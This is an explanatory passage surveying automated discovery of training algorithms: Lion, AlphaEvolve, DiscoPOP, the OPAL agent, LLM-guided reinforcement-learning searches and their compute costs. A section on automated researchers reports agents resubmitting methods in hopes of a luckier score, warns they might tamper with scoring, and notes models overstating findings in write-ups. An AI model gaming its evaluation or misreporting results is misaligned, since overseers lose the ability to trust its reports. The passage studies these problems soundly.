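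Results on other tasks were mixed. Lion needed 2.3 times fewer training steps than AdamW to generate 256-by-256-pixel images of the same quality, but gave no clear improvement on the base model of a text-to-image system. On a 731-million-parameter language model trained on books, Lion reached AdamW's final performance in half the steps. The largest language runs compared Lion with Adafactor, a variant of Adam that uses less memory, on models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Lion made no difference to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. Average scores on question-answering and other language tasks were slightly higher with Lion, but the researchers consider perplexity arguably more reliable.

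Lion's advantage also depends on the batch size. When training ViT-B/16, AdamW did best with batches of 256 images and Lion with batches of 4,096. With about 32,000 images per batch, Lion reached 77.9% accuracy and AdamW 75.4%. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which should make the gradient's sign more reliable. The researchers expected Lion to be no better than AdamW with fewer than 64 examples per batch. The proxy tasks used batches of 64, so the search found Lion without testing it on the large batches where its advantage is greatest.

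Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one extra value per model parameter instead of two. It trained ViT-B/16 on 8 chips, while AdamW needed at least 16, and its steps usually ran 2 to 15% faster. Google also used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search ads.

Lion's own developers reported the accuracy gains, and they may have known better how to tune Lion than the optimizers they compared it with. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues, 2025) raises this possibility. In its tests, Lion trained fastest, but AdamW produced the models that did best on language tasks. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) likewise attributes many reported speedups over AdamW to insufficient tuning.

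## What changes when a language model proposes the edits?

The search that led to Lion made its edits at random, and most of them were useless. A language model has learned from a lot of code and many papers on optimization, so it can propose edits with some rationale. In LLM-guided search, the model only proposes the edits. An evaluator still scores each program, and the search still uses those scores to choose which programs to build on.

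### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, which combined a language model with evolution to find new mathematical constructions. It evolved one Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from a small language model, so each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so it can run tests of around 100 compute-hours each, including training runs.

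The user describes the problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program can be crude, but it has to run, and marks in the code show which parts AlphaEvolve may change. The evaluator is usually a Python function that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It takes a parent program from its database, along with some other programs as inspiration.
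2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions. The user can add equations or whole papers.
3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of the parent's code and the new code to put in its place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the result.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database, where the program may become a parent in turn.

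In the white paper's example, a language model proposes edits to a program that trains an image classifier. It increases the number of layer blocks from three to six and replaces Adam with AdamW, with the explanation that weight decay should reduce overfitting. Random mutation would have to build up such a change one line at a time. But both edits are standard practice, so the language model's knowledge may also keep the search close to what people already do.

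Several parts of AlphaEvolve resemble the search for Lion. It runs new programs through small tests first and moves them on to harder ones only if they do well, much as funnel selection does. Its database keeps different kinds of good programs, partly by letting separate populations evolve side by side, so that one early success doesn't dominate the search. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to put in a formula, such as simplicity, which people had to judge themselves at the end of the search for Lion.

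Writing a good evaluator can be the hardest part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions.

### Removing evolution, context or the larger model

Google DeepMind used two mathematical problems to test which parts of AlphaEvolve matter. One was finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. The other was the kissing number problem, the problem of finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

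- Without evolution, every prompt contained the same starting program, so no edit could build on an earlier success.
- Without context, the prompts left out the extra information about the problem.
- With the small model only, AlphaEvolve lost the occasional better suggestions of the larger one. The full system used Gemini 2.0 Flash for most proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for the rest.

The researchers tested the first two changes on both problems and the third only on matrix multiplication. All three clearly worsened the results, averaged over three runs. Limiting the edits to the loss function also clearly worsened the results on matrix multiplication, as did switching off a feature that lets the model improve its own prompts. The white paper shows these results as curves, without exact figures.

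So even with a good model, it helps to feed the results back rather than just ask many times. None of these tests replaced the language model with random edits, though, so we can't tell from them how much the model's knowledge adds over the kind of search that produced Lion. Elaborate evolutionary methods may not always be necessary. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which simple baselines matched them. The approach also doesn't depend on Google's models. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

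### What AlphaEvolve changed in Gemini's training

The white paper reports one direct improvement to the training of Gemini, Google's language model. It concerns a kernel, a low-level program that multiplies matrices on Google's TPU chips. A large matrix doesn't fit in a chip's fast memory, so the kernel divides the multiplication into smaller blocks called tiles. Tiles that are too small make the chip waste time moving data, but tiles that are too large don't fit. The best size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip, so engineers had written a heuristic to choose it.

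AlphaEvolve rewrote this heuristic. The evaluator timed the kernel on real chips, using half of a collection of matrix shapes from actual users. The researchers used the other half to check that the new heuristic also worked on shapes the search had not used. The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

These two figures fit together if the kernel was a small part of training. Suppose it took a share $f$ of the total time. Making it 1.23 times as fast saves

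$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.19\,f$$

of the total, which equals 1% when $f$ is about 5%. By the same estimate, even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would save only 5%.

These edits sped up Gemini's training without changing how it learns. The product of two matrices is the same for any choice of tiles, apart from tiny rounding differences, so training uses the same gradients and takes the same steps. Lion, in contrast, takes different steps from AdamW and produces a different model. A better update rule can also save more time than a better kernel, because it can reduce the number of steps.

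AlphaEvolve also reduced the engineers' work from several months to days, according to the white paper, or from weeks to days, according to Google DeepMind's announcement. It sped up an attention kernel by 32%, though that kernel was for running a finished model, not training one. It also found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of the computing power across Google's data centers. Google chose this formula over a deep reinforcement learning approach because it performed better and engineers could read and debug it.

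In May 2026 Google DeepMind published a report on a year of AlphaEvolve applications. It says the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers while improving the model's quality. The improved quality suggests that the edits changed more than execution speed, but the report doesn't describe them. It also mentions progress on "neural network building blocks" without naming a new update rule.

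### An optimizer for matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve did change an optimizer in its work on matrix multiplication. Finding a way to multiply two matrices with few multiplications is equivalent to writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of a few simple terms, with one multiplication for each term. The starting program guessed random terms and adjusted them with Adam until their sum came close to the array. After 15 mutations, one version of the program differed in many ways:

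- AdamW replaced Adam, and the initial numbers were much smaller.
- Each step added random noise to the parameters, part of which faded during the run.
- A soft limit restrained large parameters. With a limit of 1, for example, a parameter of 3 would become 1.2, because the program kept only a tenth of the excess. The limit itself loosened and tightened every 2,000 steps.
- A new penalty pushed the parameters towards whole and half numbers.

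A comment in the code describes some of the noise as "gradient noise", but the next line adds that noise to the parameters after the gradient step. Readers of such programs therefore can't rely on the model's comments.

Programs evolved in this way found a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires. The noise and the soft limit change how gradients become new parameters, so together they make a new update rule. But the penalty helps only because exact solutions to this problem tend to consist of integers and half-integers. The evaluator also never tested the program on a neural network.

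### DiscoPOP and a loss that rises before it falls

In 2024 a team had already used a language model to search for a learning rule for other language models. Developers often fine-tune a model on pairs of answers to the same question, where a person preferred one answer to the other. For each pair, let $y_w$ be the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, $\pi$ the model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a copy from before the fine-tuning. Then

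$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

is positive if training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard hand-designed method, minimizes $\log(1+e^{-x})$, where $x = \beta\rho$ and $\beta$ is a constant. This loss falls steadily as $x$ rises.

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) searched for a better function of $\rho$. They showed GPT-4 several known losses with their scores and asked for a new one as code. If the code passed basic checks, they used it to fine-tune a model of about 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 graded the model's answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversations. GPT-4 then received the score and proposed another loss. In an earlier trial on image classification, GPT-4 had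 tuned one known idea, tried a second and then combined them, improving the score each time.

After about 100 losses, the researchers singled out one and named it DiscoPOP:

$$f(x) = (1-s)\log(1+e^{-x}) + s\,e^{-x}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/\tau}}$$

The weight $s$ moves from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises, so the formula blends from DPO's loss into an exponential one. With $\tau = 0.05$, the loss is 0.79 at $x=-0.12$, rises to 0.88 at $x=0.07$ and falls to 0.74 at $x=0.3$. Where the loss rises, gradient descent pushes the model away from the preferred answer. This stretch includes $x=0$, where every pair begins because the model starts as a copy of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Few people would design a loss like this, and it isn't clear from the formula alone why it trains good models.

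| Loss | MT-Bench score, used in the search | Win rate against GPT-4 on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23% |
| Best in the search | 7.978 | 10.68% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21% |
| Another discovered loss (PADLL) | 7.941 | 14.07% |

All seven discovered losses listed in the paper beat DPO on the score that guided the search. On new questions, four of them did worse than DPO, including the one that had scored best. This looks like meta-overfitting. The researchers picked DiscoPOP after seeing results on the new tasks, partly for its consistent performance and partly for its unusual shape. Its lead over DPO is also modest, at two percentage points, when each win rate has a standard error of about one point. The search found usable losses, but these figures are weak evidence that DiscoPOP is better than DPO.

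### Local refinement and recycled code

More recent studies have examined what language models do during a search. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, such as planning short routes between cities and fitting equations to data. They ran each model twice on each task, with 30 generations of ten candidates per run. Models that were equally good at solving a task in a single attempt often had very different results by the end of the search.

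The strong models stayed close to good solutions and kept finding small improvements, whereas weak models drifted between very different solutions, occasionally making a large improvement and then stalling. How often a run beat its own best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the model's ability without a search did. Novelty explained almost none of it, and new ideas helped only while the search stayed near solutions that already worked.

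Frequent improvements and good final results are linked partly because a run that keeps improving will usually end higher. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers mixed models within a search to change how much it refined, and the results changed as predicted. The study used models from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and none of its tasks was to find a learning rule. If the pattern holds for learning rules, LLM-guided searches should mostly produce improved versions of the rule they start from.

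Pelleriti and colleagues studied the edits in 121 runs of four search systems with five newer models, on mathematical problems and programming contests. A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and its labels mostly matched a person's. The most common type was tuning a constant. Changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score, but the searches made them less often. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the same search had deleted earlier. The best final program was typically only four to six edits from the starting one, so most of each run explored branches that didn't lead to it.

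The contest problems came with a second, private set of tests, which exposed some overfitting. Two of the four systems overfit on at least 30% of the problems examined. On one problem, two systems improved their public scores, but on the private tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

Similar habits appear when models work on training itself. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable added new ideas to a stronger starting solution, though some of its changes only made the same calculations run faster. Prime Intellect gave recent models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a research task without internet access. The models differed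 greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

### An agent that rewrites the optimizer during training

AutoML-Zero, Lion and DiscoPOP all came from searches that compared many training runs and then fixed the rule. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) changes the rule within a single run. In its system, OPAL (optimizer with an agent in the loop), Claude Opus 5.5 monitors training and rewrites the optimizer's source code, with a separate update rule for each group of parameters. The agent can write new code if the loss jumps or the gradients in one part of the network start to oscillate, but it keeps nothing from earlier runs.

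OPAL removes the usual outer loop. Its agent sees only the run it has changed, so it has to judge from the loss curve and its own knowledge whether an edit helped.

Bai and colleagues designed OPAL for people who can afford only one serious training run and have no tuned recipe for it. They tested it on a language model of 162 million parameters for which a public contest had produced many carefully tuned recipes, but they changed the setting, either by cutting the batch size to a quarter or by training on Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz text. Starting from one of the contest's recipes, OPAL matched or beat the best of five contest recipes in each new setting. In the three languages, OPAL and one of the five recipes used an average of the weights from the last steps, while the other four used only the final weights. This may explain part of OPAL's lead over those four.

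They also compared OPAL with fixed recipes on other models. In this table, lower is better throughout:

| Task and measure | Fixed recipe | OPAL, starting from that recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic text, bits per sentence | 83.48 | 81.11 |
| Amharic text, after tuning the learning rate | 80.89 | 80.73 |
| Images from LightningDiT-XL/1, FID | 2.18 | 1.83 |
| Images from RAEv2-B, FID | 3.39 | 3.19 |

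FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. The Amharic results are the most informative because they include a tuned baseline. Trying several learning rates with a fixed rule worked better than running OPAL from the standard recipe. Much of OPAL's advantage on Amharic may therefore come from correcting a poorly chosen learning rate, which is useful when there is no budget for trying several. OPAL gained only 0.16 bits when it started from the tuned recipe.

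OPAL's figures for Chinese and Thai are means of three runs, but the other results appear to come from single runs. A gain as small as 0.16 could easily be chance. The gains on images are larger and harder to attribute to chance, although Bai and colleagues note that researchers in that field seldom tune the optimizer, so there was more room to improve.

### Two tests of AI researchers

If language models mostly refine known methods, how do they compare with human researchers? Two tests from 2026 seem to give opposite answers.

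Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether a model can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that it has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. In the full report of the same title (Owen, 2026), the best method from GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, and the best from Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about SDPO.

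In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways of training small language models to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Four agents first surveyed the published research. Then five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each failure, sharing their code and results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training time on one graphics processor.

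A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. This kept an agent from winning by improving on only one benchmark. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of the gap on both gives 0.4, while closing 80% on one and nothing on the other gives 0. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

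Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents' leading methods also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures, so they had not simply overfitted to the scores.

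| | Epoch AI | Chen, Wen and Kirchner |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Invent a method as good as SDPO | Reduce a known failure in a small model |
| Human work | One finished, published method | 30 ideas that nobody could test and revise |
| Known solutions | The models had never seen SDPO | Many, in a survey that the agents read |
| Agents' model | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Result | 15% and 2% of the human gain | Better than the best human idea on all seven failures |

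The model is unlikely to be the reason for the difference, since Fable had beaten Opus 4.8 in the image-training contest. Both tasks had a score, so that doesn't explain the difference either.

The human baselines differ greatly. SDPO is a finished method that worked well enough to publish, whereas the 28 researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents' result, by contrast, was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's general abilities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore treat the comparison as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest between agents and people.

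The tasks also call for different kinds of ideas. Epoch AI's agents had to find something they didn't already know, whereas published methods already help with sycophancy and deception. The agents in the second test relied heavily on such methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on better answers it wrote itself, an approach that builds on earlier work. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. In a single comparison on sycophancy, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap when they used the literature survey and 20.7% when they didn't.

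When the team accepted only methods that a language model judged novel, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their scores. These results fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that a good search depends more on steady refinement than on new ideas.

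In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 could choose the training data but not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution scored 65% on a test of all ten failures, close to the released Opus 4.8's 72%. That solution used only about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only the failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

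Some agents also tried to cheat. Of 1,601 methods, the team flagged 39, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result. The team found these cases by having a language model read the record of every attempt, including the agent's reasoning, after each run. These agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the team warns that others might tamper with the scoring itself. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that important parts of alignment research have no clear test like these benchmarks. People would have to judge the agents' conclusions directly, and could miss the same systematic errors the agents miss.

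## Which method wins when they are compared directly, and at what cost?

The searches in the previous sections had different goals, starting points and budgets, so we can't tell from their results which method is best. In 2025 Goldie and colleagues compared several methods directly by producing each of four learned rules from reinforcement learning in up to five ways and testing the results in the same environments. A language model did best on rules with a few familiar inputs and a good formula to start from. When a rule without memory had many unusual inputs, only neural networks worked.

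### Four rules and five methods

The rules replace different parts of a reinforcement-learning algorithm:

- Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) replaces PPO's penalty on large changes to the policy. Its seven inputs all come from two numbers: the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and the action's advantage.
- "No Features" is a simple optimizer with eight inputs: a parameter's value, its gradient and six running averages of the gradient.
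- OPEN (Optimisation for Plasticity Loss, Exploration and Non-stationarity) is an optimizer with 20 inputs. They include the progress of training, the parameter's depth in the network and the activity of the neuron it feeds.
- LPG, the forerunner of DiscoRL, has 19 inputs.

Black-box learning trains a neural network to act as the rule, using meta-gradients for LPG and evolution strategies for the others. Distillation then fits a second rule to imitate that network's outputs. Goldie and colleagues distilled networks into others of the same size, into networks with layers half as wide, and into formulas found by an evolutionary search. The fifth method, LLM proposal, follows the DiscoPOP procedure and has OpenAI's o3-mini start from a hand-designed rule.

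One reason to imitate a network that already works is that it may have adapted too closely to its training environments, and an inexact copy may lose some of that overfitting. Distillation also needs little new experience, because the copy learns from randomly generated inputs. The researchers used the training environments only to pick the best version of each copy.

Most of the rules were trained on either Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, or MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games. The tests used those five environments, three other robots, a pole-balancing task and a survival game called Craftax-Classic. LPG was trained in small grid worlds and tested on MinAtar.

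Each search ran only once, but every finished rule trained agents from 16 random seeds. Those 16 runs show how much the agents vary by chance under the same rule, but not how much the rule itself would change if someone repeated the search.

### Results for each rule

| Rule | Black-box network | LLM proposal | Copy as a network | Copy as a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | Strong in training environments | Weaker there, best in new ones | Similar, sometimes slightly better in new environments | Similar |
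| No Features | Failed to learn on Ant | Best in both | Did not fix the failure on Ant | Poor |
| OPEN without memory | Worked | Failed | Same size: slight gain in new environments after MinAtar | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | Strong in training games but overfitted | Better in new environments | Poor | Not tried |
| LPG | Worked | Not tried | Higher average on new games | Not tried |

For LPO, o3-mini started from PPO's own penalty. In the conversation that the paper prints, its first proposal crashed. The second scored 0.975, just above PPO's 0.970, and the next two scored 0.941 and 0.630. That second proposal was still the best when the search on Ant ended. With $r$ for the probability ratio, $A$ for the advantage and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the two penalties are

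$$D_{\text{PPO}} = \max\big(0,\ [\,r-\operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,]\,A\big)$$

$$D_{\text{LLM}} = |A|\,\big(|\log r|-\epsilon\big)^2$$

where the second applies only if $|\log r|$ exceeds $\epsilon$ and the change is in the direction that the advantage favours. Both leave small changes alone and discourage large ones. The new penalty is softer, though. For a good action, PPO's penalty cancels any benefit from raising $r$ above 1.2. At $r = 1.5$, the LLM's penalty cancels only about 27% of the incentive to go further.

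Goldie and colleagues' explanation is that PPO works in many environments, so a small variation on it should too. But the network also started close to PPO, so the starting point alone can't account for the difference. Evolution strategies used many more training runs to adapt the network to its training environments, which may explain why the network did better there and worse elsewhere.

### Familiar inputs and a tuned learning rate

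The LLM's clearest win was on the No Features optimizer. Its program for Ant adds the gradient to a blend of two running averages, then multiplies the sum by 1.05 if the gradient and the blend have the same sign, and by 0.95 if they don't. This resembles PowerSign, which Bello and colleagues discovered in 2017 and which makes a much stronger adjustment based on a similar comparison. Goldie and colleagues point out that o3-mini had probably seen a lot of writing about such optimizers in its training data, and that all eight inputs are easy to understand.

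The LLM's program also had an advantage over the network because it received a learning rate that the researchers had tuned for plain gradient descent in each environment, including the test environments. These rates ranged from 0.00025 for pole balancing to 1.17 for Space Invaders. The network had to work out the size of each step from its eight inputs. So the comparison shows that an LLM's formula with a tuned learning rate beats an untuned network, but it doesn't establish that the formula is the better rule. The LPO result is cleaner because every version used the same tuned optimizer.

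### Why 20 inputs were too many

On OPEN without memory, many of o3-mini's programs produced errors, and even the best ones failed as optimizers. The program printed for Ant has two visible faults. First, it multiplies each step by $1-l$, where $l$ is the parameter's depth, which runs from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last, so the last layer never changes. Second, it divides the step by the sum of 0.0000001 and the activity of the neuron that the parameter feeds. If that activity is zero, the division multiplies the step by ten million, including the random noise that the program has just added.

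The second fault may have come from the prompt, which illustrated the required format with an example that divides the gradient by the same activity measure. Goldie and colleagues had explained every input, but o3-mini had little published work to draw on for combining them.

The formula that imitated the OPEN network failed differently. For Ant, it reduces to roughly

$$-0.0004 - 0.0001 \times \text{noise}$$

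so every parameter moves in much the same direction at every step, whichever way its gradient points. The search for this formula minimized the average squared difference from the network's outputs. When those outputs are small and depend on 20 inputs, a nearly constant formula can have a low average error and still be useless for training.

For OPEN with memory, the LLM started from a better algorithm, Adam with a learning rate tuned for each environment, instead of plain gradient descent. The best program appeared early in the search and stayed close to Adam. Later attempts to use more of the inputs made the results much worse. The best program still did better than the network in new environments, probably because the network had overfitted to MinAtar.

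### What distillation achieved

Copying a network into another of the same size sometimes improved results in new environments and rarely did harm, except when the rule had a long memory. Because copying needs so little extra experience, Goldie and colleagues recommend trying it on any rule with a short memory or none. Copying into a network with narrower layers was riskier. It worked well for LPG, whose network has about 200,000 weights, but sometimes hurt the optimizers, whose networks have only around a thousand.

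Distillation failed on OPEN with memory because that rule carries information through a whole training run, which can last tens of thousands of steps. The copies were trained on sequences of only 20 or 100 steps, so their training did not cover the network's behaviour over longer periods.

Formulas fitted to a network did no better than networks in new environments, and two of them, both trained on MinAtar, produced invalid numbers there. Chen and colleagues had suggested in the Lion paper that symbolic rules should generalize better, but these results don't support that for fitted formulas. The LLM's programs are also symbolic, and several did generalize well, so generalization seems to depend more on how the search finds a rule than on whether the rule is symbolic.

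### The missing starting formula

o3-mini never tried LPG, because the researchers had no suitable formula to give it. LPG's agents output a vector with no preset meaning, and no hand-designed algorithm uses such a vector. A formula that imitated the LPG network was also impractical. To capture the network's memory over 20 steps, it would need 19 inputs for each step, or 380 variables.

Later work suggests that a starting formula isn't always necessary. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), the search evolved complete update rules and excluded the standard mechanisms of reinforcement learning. After tuning, the resulting rules were competitive on several common benchmarks. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer tasks in which an agent receives an empty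 function with only its inputs and outputs specified. They note that agents given a full program may do little more than tune its settings, but that starting from an empty file can be too hard. LPG would still be difficult for a language model to produce, because the model would have to invent both the predictions and a use for them.

### What the 2025 study can't settle

The study does not compare meta-gradients with program search. LPG was the only rule trained by meta-gradients, and the only one not tested against an LLM proposal or a formula. The study also omits direct evolution of programs, the method behind AutoML-Zero and Lion. It compares LLM proposals with networks found by evolution strategies, so its results are not a comparison of AlphaEvolve and DiscoRL.

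o3-mini also dates from January 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Even another model of the same generation might have given different results, since similar models can diverge during a search, as Zhang and colleagues found. The prompts for the optimizers contain a mistake as well. They swap the two weights in the formula for the running averages, which contradicts the Adam code in one of them. A stronger model might notice this, and might also avoid freezing the last layer. The failure on OPEN is thus weak evidence about what current models can do with 20 inputs.

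### Newer searches and stronger baselines

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger LLM-guided search, starting from three hand-designed algorithms: PPO, DQN and soft actor-critic (SAC), which people often use to control robots. The language model could rewrite up to five parts of each, such as the loss for the value function. The best programs outperformed the originals in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN.

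There was no learned rule such as DiscoRL's in this comparison, but it does show how much a gain depends on the starting program. Li and colleagues repeated nine of the SAC searches from good open-source versions, and the median gain fell to 2.6%. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, shows why:

| Starting program | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own SAC | 5,094 | 9,054 | 78% |
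| Open-source SAC | 11,002 | 11,065 | 0.6% |

The search that started from the weaker program improved it a lot but never reached the stronger program's initial performance. A large percentage gain may therefore mostly reflect repairs to a poor implementation. This wasn't true everywhere. On Ant, the search gained 27% when it started from the open-source program but only 1.4% from the team's own.

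The small gains are also less certain than the large ones. Li and colleagues picked each winner from five finalists by its scores over three full training runs, and apparently reported the scores from those same runs, which favours lucky programs. Luck can make a large difference in reinforcement learning. One evolved program for a pick-and-place robot scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9 in its three runs.

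### How many training runs each search needs

LLM searches need fewer training runs because they test fewer candidates. Li and colleagues tested about 230 programs in a typical search. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) evaluates 64 algorithms for training language models, starting from a hand-designed one called GRPO. *The Little Scientist* (2026) cites ShinkaEvolve, a system that reached leading results on several tasks with as few as 150 samples. Each of the searches for Lion tested 20,000 to 30,000 programs.

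Evolution strategies use up training runs even faster. In the 2025 comparison, each update to the rule tried 64 sets of network weights. One run on Ant takes 30 million steps, so a single update needs about 1.9 billion. Thirty LLM proposals, tested once each, would need 0.9 billion. According to Metz and colleagues, each VeLO update combined results from 10,000 to 40,000 training tasks, with every model trained to completion. One VeLO update therefore used roughly as many training runs as a whole search for Lion, though many of those runs were small.

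Meta-gradients need fewer separate runs because each stretch of experience shows how to adjust every weight in the rule, but they still use a lot of experience in total. Gaspard puts the total for Disco57 at about 34.2 billion steps, or 600 million for each of the 57 Atari games. Gaspard's own small search used 224.8 million steps, about 150 times fewer.

The savings of LLM searches don't come from testing each candidate more cheaply. Li and colleagues estimate that fully training all 230 candidates would take about 1,330 GPU-hours, or nearly six hours each. They reduced this to about 87 by testing in stages:

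1. Every program trains for 50,000 steps with one random seed.
2. The most promising ones train for 200,000 steps with two seeds.
3. Five finalists train for a million steps with three seeds.

The LLM search then averages about 23 minutes per candidate. The search that found Lion tested around 25,000 programs on 100 chips in 72 hours, or about 17 chip-minutes each. The hardware differs, but the time per candidate is similar, and the LLM search tested about one-hundredth as many candidates.

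Staged testing may eliminate a program that learns slowly at first before its advantage appears. Li and colleagues compared their method with a search that gave every candidate full training, which limited it to 13 candidates. The staged search scored 10.7% higher on average on four SAC tasks, but the 13-candidate search did better on both PPO tasks. The 13-candidate search also lacked other features of the full method, so the results don't isolate the effect of staged testing.

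### Total compute

To compare the searches, we have to convert their units. Chen and colleagues report 3,000 TPU v2 chip-days for Lion, which equals ten searches that each used 100 chips for three days. DiscoRL's figures count cores, and a TPU v3 chip has two. Disco57 used 1,024 cores for 64 hours, according to *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article. That is 65,536 core-hours, or 32,768 chip-hours. Disco103, a later DiscoRL rule discovered on 103 environments, used twice as many cores for 60 hours. VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months are about 120,000 chip-days if we count each TPU as one chip.

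| Search | Reported compute | Approximate chip-days or GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 4,000 TPU-months | 120,000 |
| Lion, all searches | 3,000 TPU v2 days | 3,000 |
| Disco103 | 2,048 TPU v3 cores for 60 hours | 2,560 |
| Disco57 | 1,024 TPU v3 cores for 64 hours | 1,370 |
| Gaspard | 616 GPU-hours | 26 |
| Li and colleagues, one SAC search | 87 GPU-hours | 4 |

VeLO used about 40 times as many chip-days as Lion. Lion and the two DiscoRL searches used similar amounts, so this table is no evidence that meta-gradients need more or less compute than random program search. One LLM search used hundreds of times less compute than Lion or either DiscoRL search. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) reports similar figures for LLM searches, with hundreds of GPU-hours to discover a reinforcement-learning algorithm and thousands when the candidates have to pre-train language models.

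Only differences this large mean much, because a TPU v3 chip is considerably faster than a v2 and a program may use only a fraction of either chip's speed. The searches also produced different things. VeLO is meant to train almost any network, and Disco57 can train agents for many games, whereas Li and colleagues ran a new search for every task. Seventeen of their SAC searches would take about 1,500 GPU-hours if each took the same amount of compute, which is still far less than Disco57 took but no longer hundreds of times less.

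The compute used to find a rule also matters less if many people use the rule. Lion's search took 3,000 chip-days, or about six days on 512 chips. If Lion saved 10% of the compute in each 3,000-chip-day training run, about ten runs would save as much compute as the search used. VeLO would need about 400 such runs at the same saving, and its network takes longer to compute each update than a short formula does.

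The figures for LLM searches omit the compute used to train the language model. That model was trained on decades of published research, including the work on Adam and PPO, which is part of why the search needs so few attempts. A team that rents the model doesn't have to repeat that training, so its own search does take little compute. But an LLM search might not find good rules with so little compute if people hadn't already published so many of them.

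## Can people understand what the searches find?

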